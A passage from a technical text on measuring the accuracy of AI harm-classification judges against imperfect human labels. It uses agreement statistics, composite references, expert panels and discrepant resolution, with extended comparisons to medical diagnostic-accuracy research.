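| A judge that is always right | 59.9% | 99.2% | 0.68 |

A perfect judge would reach a positive percent agreement of only 59.9% with this reviewer, so the AI judge's 55.9% is close to the most that accuracy alone could achieve. Its kappa is slightly lower than a second reviewer's because it raises more false alarms.

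But the comparison is only fair if the reviewers err independently. Suppose they all misread the guideline in the same way and make exactly the same mistakes. Their error rates stay the same, but their kappa with one another rises from 0.48 to 1. The perfect judge's kappa with them remains 0.68, well below their agreement with one another. A judge that had learned the same misreading would score 1. High agreement among reviewers therefore raises the standard for the judge whether or not the reviewers are right.

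### The Alternative Annotator Test

Comparing two kappas does not establish how large a gap is acceptable or whether chance could explain it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a procedure with a yes-or-no result. They recommend at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 labeled items are usually enough.

The procedure sets aside one annotator at a time and compares that person with the judge. On each item, whichever of the two agrees with more of the remaining annotators wins. Suppose three people label the advertisement for a gun kit. Ana and Ben flag it, Carla passes it, and the judge flags it. With Carla set aside, the judge wins because it agrees with both remaining annotators and Carla agrees with neither. With Ana set aside, the judge and Ana tie because each agrees with Ben but not Carla.

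Across all items, let ρ_f be the share on which the judge does at least as well as the person set aside, and let ρ_h be the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both. A statistical test then checks whether

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the judge's labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The procedure repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them. When the researchers tried six language models on ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting.

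When harm is rare, the allowance can let a useless judge pass the test. If a judge that approves every item is compared with three reviewers from the running example, a reviewer does better than the judge on 3.1% of items, does worse on 2.8%, and ties on the rest. The difference is 0.3 percentage points and the smallest suggested allowance is 10 points, so the judge would very probably pass with 100 items. Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem with ratings of the consistency of summaries, where people gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 passed on consistency because its scores were similarly lopsided, although its ratings across the whole dataset barely correlated with the human ones (0.12). Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, which a team testing a harm judge should use.

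A newer version avoids this problem by adjusting for chance agreement. Omar and colleagues, who include all three designers of the original test, repeatedly draw three human labels per item and replace one with the judge's. They measure agreement within each panel with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. In the running example, three reviewers have an alpha of 0.48, so alpha may fall by at most 0.05. Replacing one reviewer with the judge that passes everything would lower alpha to 0.22, and that judge would clearly fail the test. The ordinary judge would lower it to 0.45 and pass, given enough items.

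Omar and colleagues also found evidence that more accurate judges are more likely to pass. In simulations with 200 items and known correct answers, 98% of judges that were more accurate than the annotators passed, compared with fewer than 5% of less accurate ones. They found the same pattern in photographs with known labels, where eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So a judge that is more accurate than its annotators usually passes when the annotators' mistakes are scattered.

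Passing the test still does not show that a judge is better than its annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets the highest possible score in their original test by always copying the majority vote. Such a judge ties with the person set aside when that person voted with the majority, and otherwise wins because it agrees with more of the remaining annotators. A judge therefore gains nothing by being right where the majority is wrong. For example, if three reviewers without medical training approve the chatbot's dangerous painkiller advice and the judge flags it, the judge loses all three comparisons. Calderon and colleagues say that researchers who want to show that a model outperforms people need labels that are known to be correct and should set ε to zero. Omar and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

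A pass also means less when the annotators barely agree. On a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, agreement among the annotators (alpha) was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using their test. Below 0.1, even a model that labels at random starts to pass. Four of the eleven models they tried on the safety ratings passed with their best prompt. These passes support replacing one of the raters with one of those four models, but they are weak evidence that the model can recognize an unsafe answer. Under the default prompt, no model passed on a hate-speech dataset, and 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed across all 20 datasets.

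### A case: *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) treats human labels as the truth and concludes that automated judges do little better than chance in tests of whether AI models can be made to produce harmful answers. The researchers compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. They supplied 2,370 themselves and hired workers through the company Labelbox for the rest. Each label was a score from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as harmful. As a check, the researchers reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

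People labeled 1,437 of the answers harmful, which is 21.6%. (The paper's text gives 78% for the harmful group and 22% for the harmless one, but its own counts show that the percentages are swapped.) If the 5% disagreement in the check reflects labeling errors, and they are equally common in both directions, the true share, t, satisfies

0.216 = 0.95t + 0.05(1 − t),

which gives about 18.5%. About 19% of the "harmful" labels would then be wrong, but only about 1% of the "harmless" ones.

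These errors matter more in the main analysis, for which the researchers selected 2,746 answers, half labeled harmful and half harmless. Even a perfect judge would appear only 90% accurate on this set. The paper reports that the judges averaged 57%, which would correspond to a true accuracy of about 59% if their errors are independent of the labelers' errors. The error rate is also quite uncertain because it rests on only ninety checks. If each assignment was a single independent label, the rate could plausibly be as high as 12%, but the corrected accuracy would still be only about 64%. Random labeling errors therefore cannot explain the judges' poor results.

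A difference in definitions could explain more of the disagreement. The labelers counted an answer as harmful if the model at least partly complied with a harmful request, even if the instructions would not have worked. A judge designed to flag only usable instructions would pass many of those answers, and it would be correct under its own definition. The review of 90 assignments could not reveal this mismatch because the researchers and the labelers used the same scale.

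The selection of answers is a larger concern. To save effort, people labeled only answers that a fifth judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. Since people called 78% of these harmless, the sample consists largely of that judge's apparent false alarms. If the other four judges tend to make the same mistakes, they will do worse on this sample than on a random one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports evidence that judges share mistakes, since one judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on the items that all the other judges got wrong. The judges' accuracy was near chance on answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, but it could therefore be much higher on ordinary output. The sample also contains no harmful answers that StrongREJECT passed, so it cannot show how often the other judges would catch them.

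## Building a better reference with panels, adjudication and combined labels

In the running example, the judge appears to catch 56% of harmful items instead of 90%, because two-fifths of the items the reviewer flagged are harmless. Calling the 56% "agreement" is honest, but many researchers would rather fix the wrong labels. Some combine several labels for each item by a fixed rule, which gives a composite reference. Others ask a senior person or a panel to decide the label, which is called adjudication. If few errors remain, the judge's apparent accuracy will be close to its true accuracy.

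### Three rules for combining labels

Suppose k reviewers label every item. The any-rater rule counts an item as harmful if at least one reviewer flags it, the majority rule if more than half do, and the all-raters rule only if all of them do. If the reviewers are equally accurate and err independently, we can calculate each rule's error rates from those of a single reviewer.

The any-rater rule misses a harmful item only if all k reviewers miss it, and passes a harmless item only if all k pass it:

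Se = 1 − (1 − Se_H)^k and Sp = Sp_H^k.

The all-raters rule reverses this:

Se = Se_H^k and Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp_H)^k.

A majority of three gets an item right if all three reviewers do, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

Se = Se_H³ + 3 · Se_H² · (1 − Se_H) and Sp = Sp_H³ + 3 · Sp_H² · (1 − Sp_H).

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, show that a composite reference distorts a test's measured accuracy exactly as a single imperfect reference with the same error rates would. The composite's sensitivity and specificity can therefore replace Se_H and Sp_H in the earlier formulas. The next table makes this substitution for the running example, where the judge's true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 95%.

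| Reference | Its sensitivity | Its specificity | Share it labels harmful | Judge's apparent sensitivity | Judge's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 85.0% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 55.9% | 94.3% |
| Any of two | 97.8% | 94.1% | 10.5% | 44.6% | 94.9% |
| Any of three | 99.7% | 91.3% | 13.3% | 36.9% | 95.0% |
| Both of two | 72.3% | 99.9% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 93.8% |
| All of three | 61.4% | 100.0% | 3.1% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
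| Majority of three | 93.9% | 99.7% | 4.9% | 85.7% | 94.7% |

The any-rater rule misses almost no harmful items, but each added reviewer makes the judge's apparent sensitivity less accurate. Each reviewer wrongly flags 3% of harmless items, and they mostly flag different ones, so three reviewers together mislabel 8.7% of them. Among 40,000 items, the reference would contain 1,993 correct harmful labels and 3,318 wrong ones. Under the all-raters rule, two reviewers rarely wrongly flag the same item, so nearly all the harmful labels are correct and the judge's apparent sensitivity rises to 88%.

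However, this reference gives a poor estimate of the harm rate. It puts the rate at 3.7%, because two reviewers both flag only 72% of harmful items. A majority of three comes close on every measure. A team could also apply both rules to the same labels, taking the judge's sensitivity from one and the harm rate from the other, if it commits to that plan before seeing the results.

Neither rule requires every reviewer to read every item. Under the all-raters rule, the second reviewer needs to read only the 7.1% of items that the first flagged, because anything the first passed will count as harmless. For a majority of three, two reviewers can label everything and a third can settle the 6.8% of items on which they disagree, which is the simplest form of adjudication. If the third person is a specialist with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the judge's apparent sensitivity rises from 85.7%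 to 87.6%. That figure is optimistic, because disputed items are probably harder than average for the specialist too.

### When reviewers share a misreading

All these gains depend on reviewers making different mistakes, and reviewers who are taught the same wrong rule will make the same ones. Suppose a trainer has told everyone to flag any news report that quotes a threat, although the policy permits such reports. Suppose also that this error causes two percentage points of the 3% false-alarm rate, independent slips cause the other point, and misses remain independent. A majority vote among three reviewers removes nearly all the slips but none of the false alarms on news reports, so the judge's apparent sensitivity rises only to 65.3%. No number of reviewers could raise it above 66.6%.

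If the judge has learned the same misreading, it flags the same news reports and the bias changes direction. Its apparent sensitivity against the majority is 92.5%, higher than the true 90%. The majority vote has removed the random disagreements that lowered the judge's apparent sensitivity, but the shared errors still raise it.

The all-raters rule does help if the judge shares its false alarms with only one reviewer, perhaps because it was trained on that person's labels. Subtil and colleagues' formulas cover this case. Suppose the judge repeats every false alarm that the first reviewer makes, while the second reviewer errs independently. Against the first reviewer alone, the judge's apparent sensitivity is 94.0%. If both reviewers must flag an item, it is 90.2%, because the second reviewer also flags only 3% of the first one's false alarms. The any-rater rule keeps all those false alarms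 and gives 69.6%. It therefore helps to recruit at least one reviewer whose labels and training had no part in building the judge.

### The medical dispute over composite references

Medical researchers have used composite references for decades and disagree about their value. Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013) argue in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* that a composite reduces bias when its component tests catch each other's mistakes, and that a fixed rule is transparent and reproducible. They advise researchers to choose the tests and the rule before the study, give every patient the same tests, and repeat the analysis under another rule if they are unsure which rule is best.

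Their worked example, loosely based on a study of a rapid test for a sexually transmitted parasite, shows how much the rule for combining tests affects the results. The reference combines microscopy with a laboratory culture in 100 patients. If either positive result counts as disease, the rapid test has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 98%. If both must be positive, the same data give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 80%.

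Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) are more critical in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*. They prove that when a composite counts a case as positive if any test is positive, adding tests raises its sensitivity but lowers its specificity, unless every test has perfect specificity. The composite may therefore be no better than a single imperfect test. Dendukuri and colleagues (2018) add, in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, that results vary with how common the disease is, so studies that use the same composite may not be comparable. Both papers recommend statistical models that treat the true status as unknown.

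The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Maarten van Smeden and Johannes Reitsma helped write both the 2013 advice and the 2015 critique, and Naaktgeboren and colleagues had already warned that extra tests eventually add only false positives. The objection to adding tests applies mainly to the any-positive rule. That rule is reasonable when false positives are almost impossible, which is why *Sensitivity of ID NOW and RT–PCR for detection of SARS-CoV-2* used it to compare COVID-19 tests. Harm reviewers who wrongly flag 3% of harmless items do not meet this condition.

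The objection about prevalence applies to every rule. This table shows the judge's apparent sensitivity at different harm rates, assuming independent errors and a true sensitivity of 90%.

| True harm rate | One reviewer | Any of three | Both of two | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.3% | 6.0% | 42.9% | 27.3% |
| 1% | 23.9% | 13.8% | 80.7% | 71.5% |
| 5% | 55.9% | 36.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
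| 20% | 79.5% | 67.9% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

A majority vote of three reviewers is nearly good enough at a 5% harm rate but badly misleading at 0.1%, where even a false-alarm rate of 0.26% produces more wrong harmful labels than right ones. At that rate, a team needs stricter confirmation of each flag. Requiring all three reviewers to agree would give 86.4%, but only if they share no false alarms.

### Typhoid: 21 studies and no common reference

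Typhoid researchers have designed their own composite references, which makes their results hard to compare. The usual reference is blood culture, which gives almost no false positives but misses about half of all cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 139 papers on typhoid tests. Among the 21 studies that stated they used a composite reference, no two used the same one. Some combined culture with an antibody test, others with symptoms, and they set different thresholds for a positive result. A difference in reported accuracy could therefore come from the tests or from the references.

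Storey and colleagues propose that everyone adopt one standard composite. Their numerical example shows why this may not be enough. They assume a new test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a group where 20% have typhoid. The composite requires fever plus a positive result from either blood culture or a second test that is right 85% of the time. If all the tests err independently, the new test's apparent sensitivity is the correct 80% against culture alone, but only 52.5% against the composite. The composite finds more cases than culture does, but it introduces false positives.

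The composite estimates both sensitivity and specificity to within five points only when the new test shares many errors with the second test. The shared errors then raise the new test's apparent accuracy about as much as the composite's other errors lower it. This is hard to rely on because researchers rarely know how strongly two tests' errors are related.

Even a standard composite would not make studies from different settings comparable. Storey and colleagues report that 2.3% of blood cultures were positive in community surveillance in five Asian countries, compared with 72.8% among patients with suspected typhoid in a Vietnamese hospital study. If those were the true rates of typhoid, the same new test, measured against the same composite, would have an apparent sensitivity of 19% in the first setting and 76% in the second.

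Storey and colleagues also find that when only 5% of patients have the disease, a single test with 50% sensitivity and perfect specificity gives nearly correct results if errors are independent. So when harm is rare, one reviewer who flags only clear violations can be more useful for measuring a judge's sensitivity than three who flag anything suspicious.

### Expert panels

Unlike a fixed rule, an expert panel can take account of why a reviewer flagged an item, because its members examine all the available information about a case before they decide. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies that used panels, most often for psychiatric, heart or lung conditions.

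Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. Bertens and colleagues consider this low because researchers convene panels for difficult diagnoses. About 60% of the panels whose expertise was known covered more than one specialty. The studies combined initial assessment, decision and handling of disagreements in 17 ways, and 83% left out information needed to repeat the procedure. Only 36% explained how they handled disagreements.

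There was also little evidence that a panel would reach the same verdict twice. Of the 81 studies, a third mentioned reproducibility and 17 gave a figure for it. Reporting has remained a problem. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) set out 20 reporting standards for expert assessments and checked 30 published studies against them. On average, the studies left out a third of the items.

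Researchers also have to choose between combining independent votes and holding a discussion. In Bertens and colleagues' review, 51 studies reached decisions in a joint meeting and 17 combined individual verdicts. A meeting lets someone who has noticed a decisive detail tell the others, but it also lets a confident or senior member talk colleagues out of correct verdicts.

Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, tried both steps in a pilot with three experts and 11 patients who had suspected brain disease. The experts first answered three questions about each patient alone, then met to discuss the cases they disagreed on. Their agreement rose from 52% to 94%, but their average confidence stayed at 85%. The rise does not show that the diagnoses became more accurate, because nobody knew the correct diagnoses. One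 expert thought the members had not contributed equally to the discussion. Handels and colleagues cite an earlier dementia study in which a majority vote was about as accurate as a forced consensus.

The best compromise seems to be for panel members to vote independently, then discuss the cases that remain unresolved. In *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of fainting, three specialists gave separate verdicts and met only about the patients they had not agreed on. The separate verdicts record the original disagreement, which would be lost if the panel only made a joint decision.

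Panels should also be able to record doubt. *Dichotomization of the reference standard* (Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2018) warns that forcing a panel to answer yes or no on uncertain cases can bias the test's measured accuracy. If members state how certain they are, researchers can check whether leaving out the doubtful items or giving them less weight changes the judge's score.

### Whether the panel should see the judge's verdict

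Showing a panel the judge's verdict and stated reason can inflate the judge's measured accuracy, even though panels normally work better with more information. If either influences the reference label, the judge is partly scored against itself. This is called incorporation bias.

The effect is easy to underestimate. In the running example, suppose the reviewer sees the judge's verdict and adopts it on half of the items where they would otherwise disagree, regardless of who is right. The judge's apparent sensitivity rises from 55.9% to 80.8%, and its apparent specificity rises from 94.3% to 97.1%, above the true 95%. With the same reviewer, a worthless judge that flags 10% of items at random would appear to have 63% sensitivity and 95% specificity, both higher than the real judge's figures when the reviewer works blind.

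Hiding the judge's output from reviewers can also produce wrong labels. Suppose a post offers drugs in slang that the reviewers do not know, and the judge flags it with a reason that explains the slang. Reviewers who cannot see that reason will label the post harmless, and the judge's correct flag will count as a false alarm.

*METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* (Taylor, Mallett and colleagues, 2014) is the protocol for a British trial comparing two scans for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. It explains that showing the panel the scan results could make the scans look too accurate, while withholding them could lead the panel to the wrong diagnosis, because no other single test settles whether the small bowel is diseased. The researchers chose to show the panel everything, including both scans and six months of follow-up.

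The trial's investigators considered having each panel decide without the scans, then see them and decide again, but rejected this as too laborious for a trial that planned to recruit 334 patients. Instead, each panel records how clear-cut it found every test and whether its decision was unanimous. If a panel let an uncertain MRI result override two clear results from other tests, that would be a warning sign of incorporation bias. The trial's statistician and lead investigator check the first 50 patients for such cases and can order a second panel review. These records can reveal the bias, but they cannot remove it from the accuracy figures.

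Staging is much more practical for harm labels. A reviewer can read a post, submit a verdict and see the judge's reason within minutes on the same screen. In a pilot by Handels and colleagues, a panel of experts used a similar web form, which locked their first answers before showing them what had happened to the patient over the next two years. The experts took about six minutes per case.

The team can then score the judge against both sets of labels. If the scores are similar, seeing the judge's output made little difference. If they are far apart, the team has to find out whether reviewers learned something from the output or merely deferred to it. The team could test this by showing reviewers an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict on a random subset of items. If reviewers change their minds just as often, they are probably responding to the fluency of the judge's reasons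 rather than the evidence in them.

### A labeling protocol for harm

The protocol below adapts these practices to a harm judge. Bertens and colleagues found little evidence on which panel design works best, so the protocol relies mainly on the arithmetic above and on medical practice.

| Stage | Who decides | What they see | What the team records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | Two trained reviewers who did not label the judge's training data | The item, its context and the policy, but neither the judge's output nor each other's labels | Verdict, certainty, the policy clause applied and a short reason |
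| Adjudication | A policy specialist, joined by a subject expert where needed | The same material, then the reviewers' reasons without their names | Verdict before and after reading the reasons, certainty, and whether the policy settles the case |
| Disclosure, on a random subset | The same adjudicator | The judge's verdict and reason | Second verdict and the reason for any change |

The sample should include items that the judge passes as well as those it flags. Otherwise the team cannot learn how much harm the judge misses. *Symptom checkers*, a paper on apps that advise patients about their symptoms, criticizes earlier evaluations because none followed up even a random subset of the people the apps had rated low priority.

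Reviewers should see the surrounding conversation even if the judge does not, since a reference based on the same limited view will miss the same things. But the policy has to be clear about whether that context counts. A history of harassment between two users is irrelevant if the policy bans only messages that are threatening in themselves. If it bans harassment, the history may make a message a violation, and failing to flag that message is an error even though the judge wasn't shown the history.

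The adjudicator should read every item on which the two reviewers disagree and every item that both flagged, plus a random sample of those that both passed. For 4,000 items in the running example, this means 272 disagreements, 148 agreed flags and, say, 300 of the 3,580 agreed passes, or 720 items in all. (Sending the adjudicator only the items on which the judge and the humans disagree is a different procedure, with a bias of its own.)

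Rechecking the agreed flags is meant to catch misreadings that reviewers share. If reviewers had all learned to flag news reports that quote threats, as in the earlier example, the agreed flags would include about 76 harmless reports. With independent errors, only three or four of the 148 agreed flags would be wrong, so rechecking them would be almost pointless.

Shared misses are harder to find. If the adjudicator finds no harmful items among the 300 sampled passes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. That would mean about 36 missed items among all the agreed passes, when the whole sample contains only about 200 harmful ones. Checking more agreed passes would narrow this range, but it would take more specialist time.

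More sampling doesn't help if the adjudicator shares the misreading. Handels and colleagues cite advice to choose experts who are likely to make different kinds of errors, so for dangerous medical advice, a clinician is a better addition than another policy specialist. The person who wrote the judge's instructions is a poor choice of adjudicator, because any misunderstanding of the policy would affect both the judge and the reference. Pinterest may face this risk, since its policy specialists both review the policy text given to the model and label the gold set.

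The team should keep every individual label and publish a table of how often the judge flagged items for each combination of reviewers' verdicts, as Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend for composite reference standards in medicine. With two reviewers and an adjudicator, the table has at most eight rows. Other researchers can use it to rescore the judge under a different rule or to fit a model that weights raters by their estimated accuracy, neither of which they can do with only the final labels.

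## Re-examining only the cases where judge and human disagree

The labeling protocol in the previous section has a specialist read 720 of every 4,000 items, regardless of the judge's verdicts. A cheaper routine is to score the judge against the existing labels, send only the mismatches to a senior reviewer, correct the labels the reviewer overturns, and score the judge again. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis.

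Re-examining only the disagreements avoids wasting expert time. When a judge and a human give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong, so every item the expert reviews contains an error. In the running example, the two disagree on 3,366 of 40,000 items. If they err independently, only 87 of the other 36,634 items have wrong labels, and an expert would have to read about 420 of them on average to find one.

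*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) applied the routine to two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, that check news summaries for claims the article does not support. In one set of 235 summaries, both judges matched the original human label on 194, and the researchers counted those labels as correct without re-examining them. Two of the researchers re-examined the other 41 and replaced the labels they disagreed with. Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

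### The errors that nobody reopens

The next table shows how many wrong labels remain in the running example after the senior reviewer settles every disagreement, assuming the reviewer is always right.

| | Items, independent errors | Wrong labels left | Items, errors shared as far as possible | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,587 | 57 | 2,840 | 1,140 |
| Human flags, judge passes | 1,253 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
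| Human passes, judge flags | 2,113 | 0 | 860 | 0 |
| Both pass | 35,047 | 30 | 36,300 | 200 |

All the remaining errors are ones that the judge and the human made together, and the rescoring credits the judge for each of them. Let w₁ be the number of harmless items that both flag and w₂ the number of harmful items that both pass. If the judge flags T of the P harmful items, then

rescored sensitivity = (T + w₁) / (P + w₁ − w₂).

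With independent errors, this is (1,800 + 57) / (2,000 + 57 − 30) = 91.6%. Both w₁ and w₂ raise the fraction, and the same holds for specificity, so with a perfect reviewer the rescored figures are never too low. How far they exceed the true values depends on how many errors the judge and the human share.

| Overlap of errors | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
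|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 55.9% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Half the maximum | 77.9% | 96.6% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| The maximum | 100% | 100% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| True values | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% |

The procedure works very well in the top row. In the middle row, it turns a 12-point underestimate into an overestimate of nearly 7 points, so a judge that misses one in ten harmful items appears to miss one in thirty. In the maximum-overlap row, the senior reviewer reads a great deal but changes almost nothing.

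Rescoring also doesn't reliably rank two judges in the right order. An earlier section compared the usual judge with a worse one, 80% sensitive and 93% specific, whose errors overlap with the human's as far as possible. The human is right in every dispute with the worse judge, so rescoring leaves that judge's measured sensitivity and specificity at 96.5% and 95.9%. The usual judge's errors are independent of the human's, and its figures rise only to 91.6% and 95.1%, still below the worse judge's.

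### A reviewer who leans toward the judge

The reviewer in these calculations never errs. An ordinary specialist, with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would give almost the same rescored figures if the specialist's errors were independent of everyone else's. But a reviewer who tends to side with the judge makes the judge's scores too high, and one who always deferred would give it a perfect score. If the reviewer reads the judge's reason and accepts one in five of its wrong verdicts, with errors otherwise independent, the judge's rescored sensitivity is 94.2% instead of 91.6%, and its specificity is 96.1% instead of 95.1%.

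This is incorporation bias again, and discrepant resolution is especially prone to it. Hiding the judge's verdict is not enough, because a reviewer who receives only disputed items and sees the human label can infer the verdict. Atasoy and colleagues showed their adjudicators the original label along with each model's reason and the passage it flagged, and they suggest that this material can influence decisions. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models being evaluated. Whenever both models disagreed with the original label and the adjudicators stayed split, the models' label automatically became final.

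### The chlamydia dispute

Medical researchers argued about this in the 1990s, when laboratories were evaluating new tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The established reference was culture, which means growing the bacterium from a patient's sample. As with whooping cough and typhoid, culture misses many infections but rarely gives a false positive. The new tests amplified the bacterium's DNA and could detect infections that culture missed. Those detections were counted as false positives, so laboratories retested the disputed samples.

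*The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) was the first published criticism of the method, at least twelve years after it came into use. Hadgu followed it with a longer paper in 1997, and Miller's *Bias in discrepant analysis* appeared in 1998. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, summarize the finding that even a perfect retest leaves sensitivity and specificity biased upward. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) found that the bias is usually upward and depends on the accuracy of all three tests. Its size also depends on the share of infected samples, particularly for sensitivity when that share is low. In the running example, at a harm rate of 0.1%, the judge catches 36 of the 40 harmful items, a sensitivity of 90%. But the judge and the human also both flag the same 60 harmless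 items by coincidence, which raises the rescored sensitivity to 96.6%.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998) wrote the main published defense of this practice, *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*. They studied a common one-sided version, in which the laboratory retests only samples that are positive on the new test and negative on culture. They found that the remaining bias in specificity was small and generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. They conceded that the bias in sensitivity depends heavily on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly less.

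That condition matters even more for harm labels. Suppose a team retests only the items that the judge flags and the human passes. In the running example, the judge's rescored sensitivity is 91.4% if the human never raises a false alarm, 77.4% if human specificity is 99%, and 59.7% if it is the usual 97%. It falls because nobody corrects the human's false alarms. The judge's specificity comes out correctly at 95.0% with the usual reviewer. The defense therefore holds for a team that wants only the judge's specificity, but it offers little to a team that wants to know how much harm the judge misses.

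Alonzo and Pepe use real data to show that a few infections missed by both tests can change the sensitivity estimate. Researchers had tested 324 people at clinics in China and Taiwan with culture and with the antigen test being evaluated. The antigen test detected 20 of the 23 infections that culture found, or 87.0%. The two tests disagreed on ten people. Retesting those ten with PCR raised the antigen test's sensitivity to 24 out of 26, or 92.3%. But the researchers had also run PCR on the 294 people who were negative on both tests, and two were positive. Counting those two as infected lowers the sensitivity to 24 out of 28, or 85.7%. Alonzo and Pepe preferred a composite reference that counts anyone positive on culture or PCR as infected, which gives a sensitivity of 82.8%.

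They also report that some researchers kept using discrepant resolution because they considered its faults more tolerable than culture's. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that neither estimate is always closer to the truth. The resolved estimate is much better than the original when errors are independent, as in the running example, but it can be worse when many errors are shared.

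### Why the FDA rejects the practice

The FDA's 2007 guidance shows how this can go wrong, using the same 220-person example it uses to explain agreement. The new test and the older one disagree on nine people, and a perfect resolver agrees with the new test on eight of them. If researchers revise the table to match the resolver, overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. Treating the revised table as a measure of accuracy gives the new test a sensitivity of 45/46, or 97.8%. Its true sensitivity is 86.3%, so the unrevised figure of 90.9% was closer. The revised figure is too high because both tests missed six sick people, whom the revised table counts as healthy. If the tests' errors were independent, only one or two sick people would have been missed by both.

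The FDA objects that researchers who revise the table assume, without checking, that two matching results are correct. The revised reference also has no clear meaning, since it is the older test for some people and the resolver for others, and the new test's result helps decide which. Finally, revision can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so agreement cannot fall. In the running example, even settling disputes by coin toss would raise overall agreement from 91.6% to 95.8% on average. The FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" and recommends that researchers who retest disputed cases report the results beside the original table, without changing it.

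Practice still varies. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated its discrepancies but did not recalculate the test's performance. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports a positive agreement of 95.3% after resolution, although 34 of the 62 discrepancies remained unresolved. *Detection of protozoan and helminth parasites in concentrated wet mounts of stool* evaluates an AI system that looks for parasites in microscope images. Resolution raised the number of confirmed positives from 265 to 477, and the AI's positive agreement with the enlarged list was 98.9%. Many of the additions were probably real parasites that people had overlooked. But the AI's detections prompted much of the extra searching, so a parasite that both the AI and the original examination missed had little chance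 of being added.

Disagreements alone are enough to show whether the judge or the human is right more often, because items on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out of the comparison. In the running example with independent errors, a perfect reviewer would side with the judge on 1,353 disputed items and with the human on 2,013. The human is therefore right on 660 more items, or 1.65% of the total. This difference is exact even though neither rater's accuracy is known. The same logic applies to two judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a judge called JEV with GPT-6 and uses human decisions on their disputes to re-estimate the gap between them. It describes the corrected accuracy figures as a sensitivity analysis and "not a new accuracy".

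### Sampling the agreements as well

The senior reviewer can fix this by also reading a random sample of the items on which judge and human agree. Hawkins and colleagues credit the idea to a 1998 FDA document by Meier, and the FDA's guidance accepts it. Each item's weight is then one divided by its chance of selection. If the reviewer reads one in eight of the items that both judge and human passed, each harmful item found among them counts as eight.

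Here is an invented sample of 4,000 items, in which judge and human share roughly half as many errors as they could.

| | Items | Reviewed | Found harmful | Each counts for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 220 | 110 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Human flags, judge passes | 63 | 63 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Human passes, judge flags | 149 | 149 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Both pass | 3,568 | 446 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
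| Total | 4,000 | 768 | | | 196 |

The judge flagged an estimated 160 + 19 = 179 of the 196 harmful items, a sensitivity of 91.3%. The same calculation for harmless items gives a specificity of 95.0%, and the estimated harm rate is 196/4,000, or 4.9%. Discrepant resolution on the same data would have given a sensitivity of 239/248, or 96.4%. The reviewer now receives agreed and disputed items mixed together, so they can no longer infer the judge's verdict from the human label.

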